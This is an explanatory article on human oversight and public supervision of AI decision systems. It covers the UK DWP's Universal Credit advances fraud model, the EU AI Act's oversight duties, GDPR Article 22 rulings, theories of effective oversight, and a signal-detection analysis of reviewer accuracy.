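# Human oversight and public supervision of artificial intelligence in democratic societies

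## Who watches AI, and what they watch for

Democracies check artificial intelligence (AI) through human oversight and public supervision. In human oversight, a person watches an AI system's work and has the power to correct, overrule or stop it. In public supervision, a public body checks whether firms and government agencies follow the rules on AI, and acts when they do not. They use both because AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and the people affected can seldom examine the systems themselves. Both rest on the older idea of accountability, that people with power must explain their conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

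### One benefit claim, from the official to Parliament

In the United Kingdom, people who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth about £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Since around 2022 it has used a machine-learning model, trained on past fraud cases, to score requests for risk. Staff review those that score above a threshold, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*.

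According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 entry in the government's public register of algorithms, the model refers high-scoring requests to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The official does not see the score and is not told that a model selected the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so officials can infer little from a referral. Claimants whose requests are approved after review typically wait one day longer than those whose requests were not flagged. A refusal does not decide the Universal Credit claim itself, and the claimant can ask for an advance again.

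Hiding the score guards against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, because officials cannot defer to a number they never see. But officials who cannot tell the model's referrals from the others also cannot notice if the model keeps picking out the wrong people. Officials also do not see every request. The DWP says there is "always a human intervention and decision", which is true of flagged requests, but in the same entry it mentions that it approves some requests automatically, so an official may never look at a fraud that the model misses.

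Someone above the official therefore has to look for patterns, and in this case the department does so itself. DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, compared how often the model flagged people in each group with how often officials then declined the flagged requests. The department reasoned that a higher flagging rate is acceptable if the flags are also right more often. That was true for claimants under 35, compared with those aged 35 to 44, but in some other age groups the model flagged people more often and was right less often. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials declined the flagged requests of both at the same rate. The department conceded that "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect". It still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain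 it.

An outsider might have pressed harder on the gaps in that assessment. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department measured, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. The assessment also counts a flag as correct whenever an official declines the request, so it measures the model's accuracy against the officials' own decisions. Those decisions also train the model. The last of the six steps in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) is to feed the outcome of each review back into the algorithm. If officials were too ready to refuse a certain kind of claimant, they could make the model look accurate while training it to flag more of the same people.

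The department in this case built its model in-house, but agencies elsewhere often buy their systems, which brings in a company as well. The UN human rights office regards public procurement as a major gap because the rules for buying AI may lack strong standards on human rights or transparency, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The contract can also shift responsibility for harm to the agency. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often worse placed to spot a risk or prevent harm.

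Regulators oversee both the agency and the company. In oral evidence for the same inquiry, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three regulators: Ofcom, which regulates communications, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The advances model uses personal data and treats groups differently, so at least the last two have reason to examine it, but neither is responsible for the whole model. The committee concluded that many British regulators each deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates their work, and it called for a new AI regulator.

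Parliament can learn about government AI through the National Audit Office, which audits departments on its behalf. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the office counted one deployed machine-learning model at the DWP and four more in development and testing. Its head attended the December 2025 hearing *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), where MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, questioned the department's leaders. By then, the auditor had declined for 37 years running to give the department's accounts a clean opinion because of the level of fraud and error in benefit payments.

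At the hearing, Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, promised to send the MPs figures. His letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), reports that over three years officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department had written in the register that the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. The two statements can both be true, since Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with a much larger indirect effect. But he also admits that the department runs no random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the model.

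MPs have extracted other commitments this way. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that they asked the department to share its fairness results, "in confidence if necessary". Schofield undertook to report every year on how its data analytics affect protected groups. But a question can fail if its wording doesn't match how the system works. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of the figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be strictly right, because the advances model sends a request to an official who decides on a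 payment, not to an investigator.

Campaigners and courts become involved when official channels don't provide enough information. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain a February 2024 internal analysis of the fraud detection model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. The department has resisted disclosing more. It went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, and its register entry withholds the model's design, its datasets and even how often staff use it. Some secrecy is defensible,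 since a fraudster who knew what raises the score could work around it, but it also disadvantages honest claimants. The DWP says they can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way, with no separate route for cases the model picked, but a tribunal can hardly examine the model's part in a refusal if the claimant does not know it had one.

### Three checks with different objects

Human oversight, supervision and accountability apply to different things. An official who reviews a request oversees a system, one output at a time. An equality regulator or auditor supervises an organisation, checking its testing, its records and whether it is honest about both. Parliament and the courts hold to account the people who exercise power, including the ministers who chose to use the system and the regulators.

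Each of these can work well while another fails. Even if officials decided every flagged request correctly, legitimate claimants from abroad would still wait the extra day more often than British ones, because the model sorts people before any official looks. Reviewers cannot correct this, but a supervisor could order the department to retrain the model or withdraw it. Even if a supervisor found the department in full compliance with the law, it would remain a political question whether the fraud prevented justifies a day's delay for thousands of people with bills to pay. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that an AI system in public use is a policy, written into a computational tool and set inside an institution. The score at which a request counts as high-risk is a small part of welfare policy, and it is hard to see why analysts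 alone should decide it.

### Where the reviewer stands

People who write about oversight usually distinguish three positions for a reviewer. The terms for these positions come from the 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote.

- A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, typically by approving or rejecting each output before it takes effect.
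- A human on the loop takes part in the design, then watches the system run and steps in when something goes wrong.
- A human in command sets the goals, checks the overall results, including the effects on society, and decides when to use the system at all.

Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes having a human in the loop, on the loop or in command as different degrees of oversight. In the case of the advances model, they seem more like different jobs, and one system may need all three at once. The official who approves or declines a flagged request is in the loop. The analysts who test for disparities and retrain the model are on the loop. The head of the department's risk and intelligence service, whom the register names as the model's senior responsible owner, is in command. Only the official can help a particular claimant the same day,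 but the analysts are the only ones likely to notice if the model treats a whole age group badly.

The cost of staff time pushes organisations away from having a person approve each decision and towards the other two positions. A welfare office can pay staff to review a few thousand flagged requests, but a bank cannot afford to have them approve every card payment.

A person can fit any of these labels and still be unable to do the job. In a report discussed in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The reviewer also needs enough information and independence to reach a view that the system has not already shaped. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must be allowed to act on that view and be able to do so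 in the time available. He also counts the person affected by the decision as part of the arrangement, since a mistake may come to light only if that person learns of it and has somewhere to raise it.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI by the risk of its use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The second level, high risk, covers uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit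 and controlling access to essential public services. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots are subject to transparency rules. For instance, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI, including spam filters, is in the lowest level and has few or no specific requirements.

The EU AI Act classifies systems by their use, so much the same statistical technique can be harmless when it sorts email and high-risk when a welfare office uses it. The Act does not bind the DWP because the UK has left the EU, but a comparable model at a welfare agency in an EU country would probably count as high-risk.

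A firm's or agency's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them simply as developers and users. An agency that buys a fraud model is its deployer, and the company that sold it is the provider. An agency that builds a model for its own staff, as the DWP did, would be both. Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems, including the Article 14 duty to design them so that people can oversee them.

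Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The rules for other high-risk systems start in 2028.

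General-purpose models are hard to classify by use because they can do many different tasks and other firms build them into many products. Their providers cannot know every use that customers will find. The Act therefore regulates these models separately. Providers must document how their models work, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce risks that could spread widely. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them, and Orrick notes that the Omnibus widened its enforcement role.

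General-purpose models are also usually the basis of AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages. Agents are harder for a person to review than a system that produces a single output. The advances model produces one number, and an official does the rest. An agent with the same task might look up the claimant's records, write to the landlord, weigh the reply and hold back the payment. By the time anyone reviewed the last step, the earlier ones would already have had their effects.

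### When oversight is real, whether regulators keep up, and who gave them the right

It has long been hard to tell whether oversight is real. The DWP can truthfully say that a person decides every flagged request, but this doesn't show how many wrong flags those people catch. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing a newer model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, with the same assurance that staff will make all the decisions. To support that assurance with evidence, the department would need a record of what reviewers see, how often they override the system and how often they are right to do so.

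The problem for regulators is keeping up. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems before they applied. Britain's public register of algorithms held only 125 entries in early 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, and the ministry responsible told MPs that it knew some were missing, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. Supervisors cannot check a system they do not know exists, and if they learn of it two years late, the agency using it may have already replaced it.

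Monitoring bodies, meaning any institutions that watch and report on the use of power over or through AI, also raise the question of what makes them legitimate. The head of the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner are unelected, yet both can embarrass or constrain ministers whose party voters chose. Their independence makes their findings valuable, but it also means voters have no direct control over them.

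## What a human reviewer needs in order to oversee an AI system

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a human reviewer must meet four conditions to oversee an AI system effectively. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To avert a risk reliably, the reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action, the self-control to carry it out, and intentions that fit the role. They claim that a reviewer who meets all four conditions is effective and that one who lacks any of them is not.

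### Four ways to fail

Each condition can fail while the other three hold or nearly hold. Most of the real cases here come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data.

A reviewer lacks power when nothing they do can change the outcome, as with a broken stop button. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, whose members may have understood the problem and wanted to fix it, but they could not change how the algorithm was applied. Reviewers can also have formal power that they are not free to use. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could officially override an algorithm that sorted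 job seekers into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Lack of power is a less clear explanation in the Polish case, because the advisers were also overworked and poorly trained.

According to Sterz and colleagues, reviewers need to know what an AI system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. They do not need to understand the system's code. In the Basque Country, judges use a scale called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. A judge has the authority to disregard a score and good reason to get the decision right. Reportedly, though, judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically.

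Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. They imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. This person has a stop button, knows when to press it and wants to keep people safe, but isn't paying attention when it needs to be pressed. The EDPS gives the real example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Her choice to watch the show could also be called a failure of intention.

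A reviewer can meet every other requirement for oversight and still fail because of bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overturns high rankings for applicants of colour. A reviewer can also have the wrong aim without malice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, at least in theory, but management set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. The staff need not have wished anyone harm, but they were working to meet their targets, not to find errors.

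### Whether the four are enough

The claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient is hard to test. Suppose a doctor has the authority to change an AI system's diagnosis, years of training, a quiet office and real concern for the patient, but misses an error because nothing in the scan reveals it. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the doctor lacked sufficient knowledge, since for them sufficient means enough to achieve the aims of oversight. They could give the same kind of reply to any failure, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. An inspector therefore could not use it to predict which reviewers will be effective. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how much is enough.

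If the conditions are instead things that an inspector can check, such as a working override button, proper training, adequate rest and good faith, they are not sufficient. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, reviewed by doctors who are right in 80%. A conscientious doctor who disagrees with DocBot will often be wrong.

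The EDPS makes the safer claim that the conditions are necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both this paper and the 2024 one, so it looks more like a refinement than a dispute. Under this definition, the four conditions are likely causes of good oversight, and someone still has to measure whether the oversight works.

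The conditions can also be used to decide who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no real power or information. The EDPS calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

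### Meaningful human control

The same worry about blame runs through the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The group had coined the phrase, but others soon used it in different ways, as Article 36 (2016) noted. The group's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave diplomats an example of human involvement that would not count as meaningful control, in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

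Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, objected that policy-makers and engineers had adopted the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. They built one from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two necessary conditions for control over a machine:

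- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates tracking with a passenger who wants a self-driving car to get home in time for a football match. The passenger also wants to arrive safely, so a car that took sharp turns at high speed would follow the instruction without tracking the passenger's reasons. For tracing, he returns to the Uber crash. To satisfy this condition, the company would have had to train the safety driver for the role, make sure she was mentally and physically able to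 do it, and design the car so that she could act in time. Naming her as the responsible person would not have been enough.

The four conditions apply to an individual reviewer, whereas tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of machines, staff and rules. An arrangement can fail even if every reviewer in it is excellent. In the Universal Credit case, the extra delays for foreign nationals would count as a failure of tracking, however good the officials were. An arrangement can also succeed without anyone reviewing its decisions. A car's emergency brake could satisfy tracking with nobody watching it, and could satisfy tracing if an engineer who understands it is responsible for its behaviour. Tracing therefore allows a senior person who never sees an individual case to be held responsible, which is often fairer than holding the most junior person responsible.

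Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always favour a single action. One job applicant may have more experience and another more promise, with neither better overall. It is then unclear which applicant a system that tracks reasons should recommend, or what the manager who accepts its recommendation has to justify. He considers this a gap in both conditions. It also makes a reviewer's mistakes hard to count, because there may be no right answer.

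### From conditions to job descriptions

The EDPS turns the four conditions into advice for employers and designers. To give reviewers real power, designers should make the system hand over control early enough for a person to react. Employers should not punish overrides, because reviewers may otherwise accept an output they doubt for fear that it will turn out to be right. To give reviewers knowledge, the EDPS recommends expertise in the field, confidence scores, a reason for each output, and training that includes cases the system got wrong. Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the system's, so that it does not sway them.

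To keep screeners attentive, software used in X-ray security screening inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Two reviewers can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) links reviewers' intentions to their working conditions, including stable contracts, reasonable hours and a culture that treats oversight as a safeguard.

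Some of these measures can backfire. The EDPS itself warns that explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong output more. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report after every override may stop making justified overrides. The EDPS also replaces self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency in this sense is hard to distinguish from power, and a reviewer may have both and still be too bored to look at the screen.

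Boredom depends partly on how employers design the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as looking for the system's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline cases were fair. A study of twelve people is too small to show that more interesting work leads to fewer missed errors, but it suggests that the task itself causes some apparent lapses of motivation.

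Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among several people. Their framework has three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over time, and compliance oversight of whether it meets legal and contractual obligations. For each layer, an organisation fills in a template that covers the reviewers' abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. The template also covers the tools they use and how they monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

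In one worked example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first transcribes the applicants' answers, and the transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language is not English. A tool therefore warns the hiring manager of transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. Either of them can switch the scoring off.

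The exercise exposed a risk that each overseer would leave a problem to the other. The hiring manager's duty to fill the post quickly can also conflict with the duty to watch for unfairness, a weakness that Sterz and colleagues had described two years earlier. Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They showed that people can fill it in and learn from doing so, but they did not measure whether the resulting oversight reduced harm.

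### Review as error detection

One can measure a reviewer's performance by treating the reviewer as a detector of errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output, and two rates describe the reviewer. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

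The two rates combine into a measure of sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who overrides correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a sensitivity (d′) of zero. Sensitivity is separate from response bias, which is how readily a person reports an error given the same evidence. A suspicious reviewer and a trusting one can have the same d′, but the suspicious one will catch more errors and override more correct outputs.

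In terms of the four conditions, better knowledge and attention should mainly make reviewers more sensitive to errors. Fear of punishment or speed targets should mainly make them less willing to override the system. An employer who sees too few overrides therefore needs to find out which problem it has, because pressing reviewers to override more will not help them recognise errors.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catching 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 10% of the correct ones.

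| | 500 wrong recommendations | 9,500 correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 300 errors corrected | 950 errors created |
| Reviewer accepts | 200 errors remain | 8,550 stay correct |

Errors rise from 500 to 1,150, even though this reviewer is much better than chance, with a d′ of about 1.5, and catches most of the system's errors. Correct recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate introduces more errors than the reviewer corrects.

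The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Out of N recommendations, the reviewer removes H × p × N errors and adds F × (1 − p) × N. Review reduces the number of errors only if

H × p > F × (1 − p), which is the same as H/F > (1 − p)/p.

When p is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 6. With the same hit rate, they would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. Even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm with a false-alarm rate above 5.3%.

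The required ratio rises as systems improve, from 4 for a system that is wrong 20% of the time to 99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer in the example would reduce errors in any system that is wrong more than one time in seven, but would add errors to a more accurate one. The same calculation applies to DocBot if its diagnoses are yes-or-no answers and its mistakes are independent of the doctors'. Doctors who always replaced its answer with their own would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Their ratio would be 4, below the required 9, and they would double the number of errors.

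The reviewer could do better by overriding less. In the standard version of the model, with bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for someone with this sensitivity would produce only about 97 overrides in 10,000 cases. Around 62 would correct an error and 34 would create one, so errors would fall from 500 to about 472, and the reviewer would be slightly useful instead of harmful. Any larger gain would require greater sensitivity, which means better information, more expertise or more time.

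### When errors differ in cost

The break-even rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that every override reverses the decision. If an override just sends the case to a colleague for a closer look, a false alarm may only waste some time, so a reviewer who raises many of them can still be worth having.

The rule changes more when the two kinds of error do unequal harm. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does k times as much harm as overturning a correct one, H/F has to exceed only (1 − p)/p divided by k. In the example, review becomes worthwhile once k is above about 3.2, because 300 corrections then outweigh 950 new errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions when setting how much evidence a checker should demand before acting.

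Which error is worse can depend on what the system recommended. Suppose an AI system reads scans for cancer, and a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. When the system finds no tumour, the reviewer should order a follow-up on fairly slight suspicion. If 5% of these results are wrong, the ratio only has to exceed 0.95, so almost any reviewer who does better than chance will help. When the system reports a tumour, wrongly overriding it is the worse error. If 5% of these results are also wrong, the reviewer needs a ratio above 380 to justify dismissing them, and should hardly ever do so. A single instruction to "be vigilant" would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases. The EDPS suggests telling reviewers which kind of error to watch for, and contrasts missed breast cancers with legitimate bank payments that a system flags as fraud.

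Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. This may be straightforward for a wrong diagnosis, but Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. A hiring manager who raises an applicant's score may have corrected an injustice under one standard and created one under another. Choosing the standard and deciding how much weight to give each kind of error are not purely technical decisions, and each reviewer will make them privately if nobody makes them openly.

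An organisation cannot work out H and F from how often its reviewers agree with the system. The EDPS cites an audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who override every wrong output and no others will agree with it 95% of the time, but so will reviewers who override one case in 20 at random.

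To tell them apart, the organisation has to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Some should contain errors. Others should be correct but surprising, because a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* puts it. The organisation also needs enough of these cases, because a reviewer who catches five planted errors out of five has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Analysts usually add half a hit and one case, and record about 92% instead. The DWP could not calculate either rate from its fairness assessment, because the assessment treats the officials' own decisions as correct.

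## What the law requires of human reviewers

The EU AI Act regulates the conditions in which human reviewers work, and divides responsibility for those conditions between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. European law does not set the share of a system's errors that reviewers must catch, or expressly require anyone to measure it. Under data protection law, which is older, people's rights depend on whether a human took any real part in the decision.

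### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026 after the latest amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might build in a warning about poor sound quality and instruct employers to have a second manager look at borderline candidates.

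The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
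- intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of these five points match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Understanding and interpretation fall under knowledge, and overriding and stopping fall under power. The list covers self-control less well, because a reviewer can know all about automation bias and still be too tired to resist it. It leaves out intentions, and it doesn't mention time. A provider could meet all five points with a product that an employer then gives to a reviewer who has 15 seconds per case.

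Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

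### Whom the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

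Some managers at the Polish job centres discouraged overrides that the software allowed, which shows why the law needs both Article 14 and Article 26. The software might have complied with Article 14, but an inspector could argue under Article 26 that the advisers lacked authority or support. That argument would not be simple, because the Act defines neither term and preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The employer therefore initially decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

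A provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no fine for the individual reviewer.

Even when the Act lists a use as high-risk, a provider can also take its system out of that category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. One permitted reason is that the system does not replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people can over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, so the exemption may remove safeguards where automation bias is likely. However, the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

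None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the Omnibus moved the date for listed uses to December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. The Act's original wording, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, covers a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Omnibus clarified this grace period but did not remove it. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without any Article 14 safeguards, as long as its design did not change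 significantly.

### The older route through data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers many of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

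Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign every output. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes how Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this through joint guidelines. The authorities advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that anything less is a "token gesture". In a 2022 case about automated checks on airline passengers, the EU Court of Justice similarly required governments to give the officials who review matches clear and precise rules.

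In December 2023 the Court went further and ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The Court saw that this would leave a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

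Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for reviewers. Corrêa and colleagues take it to mean that human involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome. On this view, a bank could comply by giving its loan officers real authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think that authority is not enough. On their reading, a decision is automated if the score was decisive in practice, even if the loan officer had full power to depart from it. They conclude that a deployer could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

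Laux and Ruschemeier's reading fits the facts better, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Their reading also leaves banks with a problem of proof, since frequent agreement with the score does not show whether loan officers are deferring to it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that a company making such an assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, and the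 company need not hand over its algorithm. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

This ruling also helps reviewers, but only indirectly. Someone who knows that an old address lowered their score can tell the reviewer that the address is wrong, which gives the reviewer a fact to check that was not on the screen.

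The text of Article 22 may still change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the European Commission for proposing to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

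### Britain's new rules and the gap beside them

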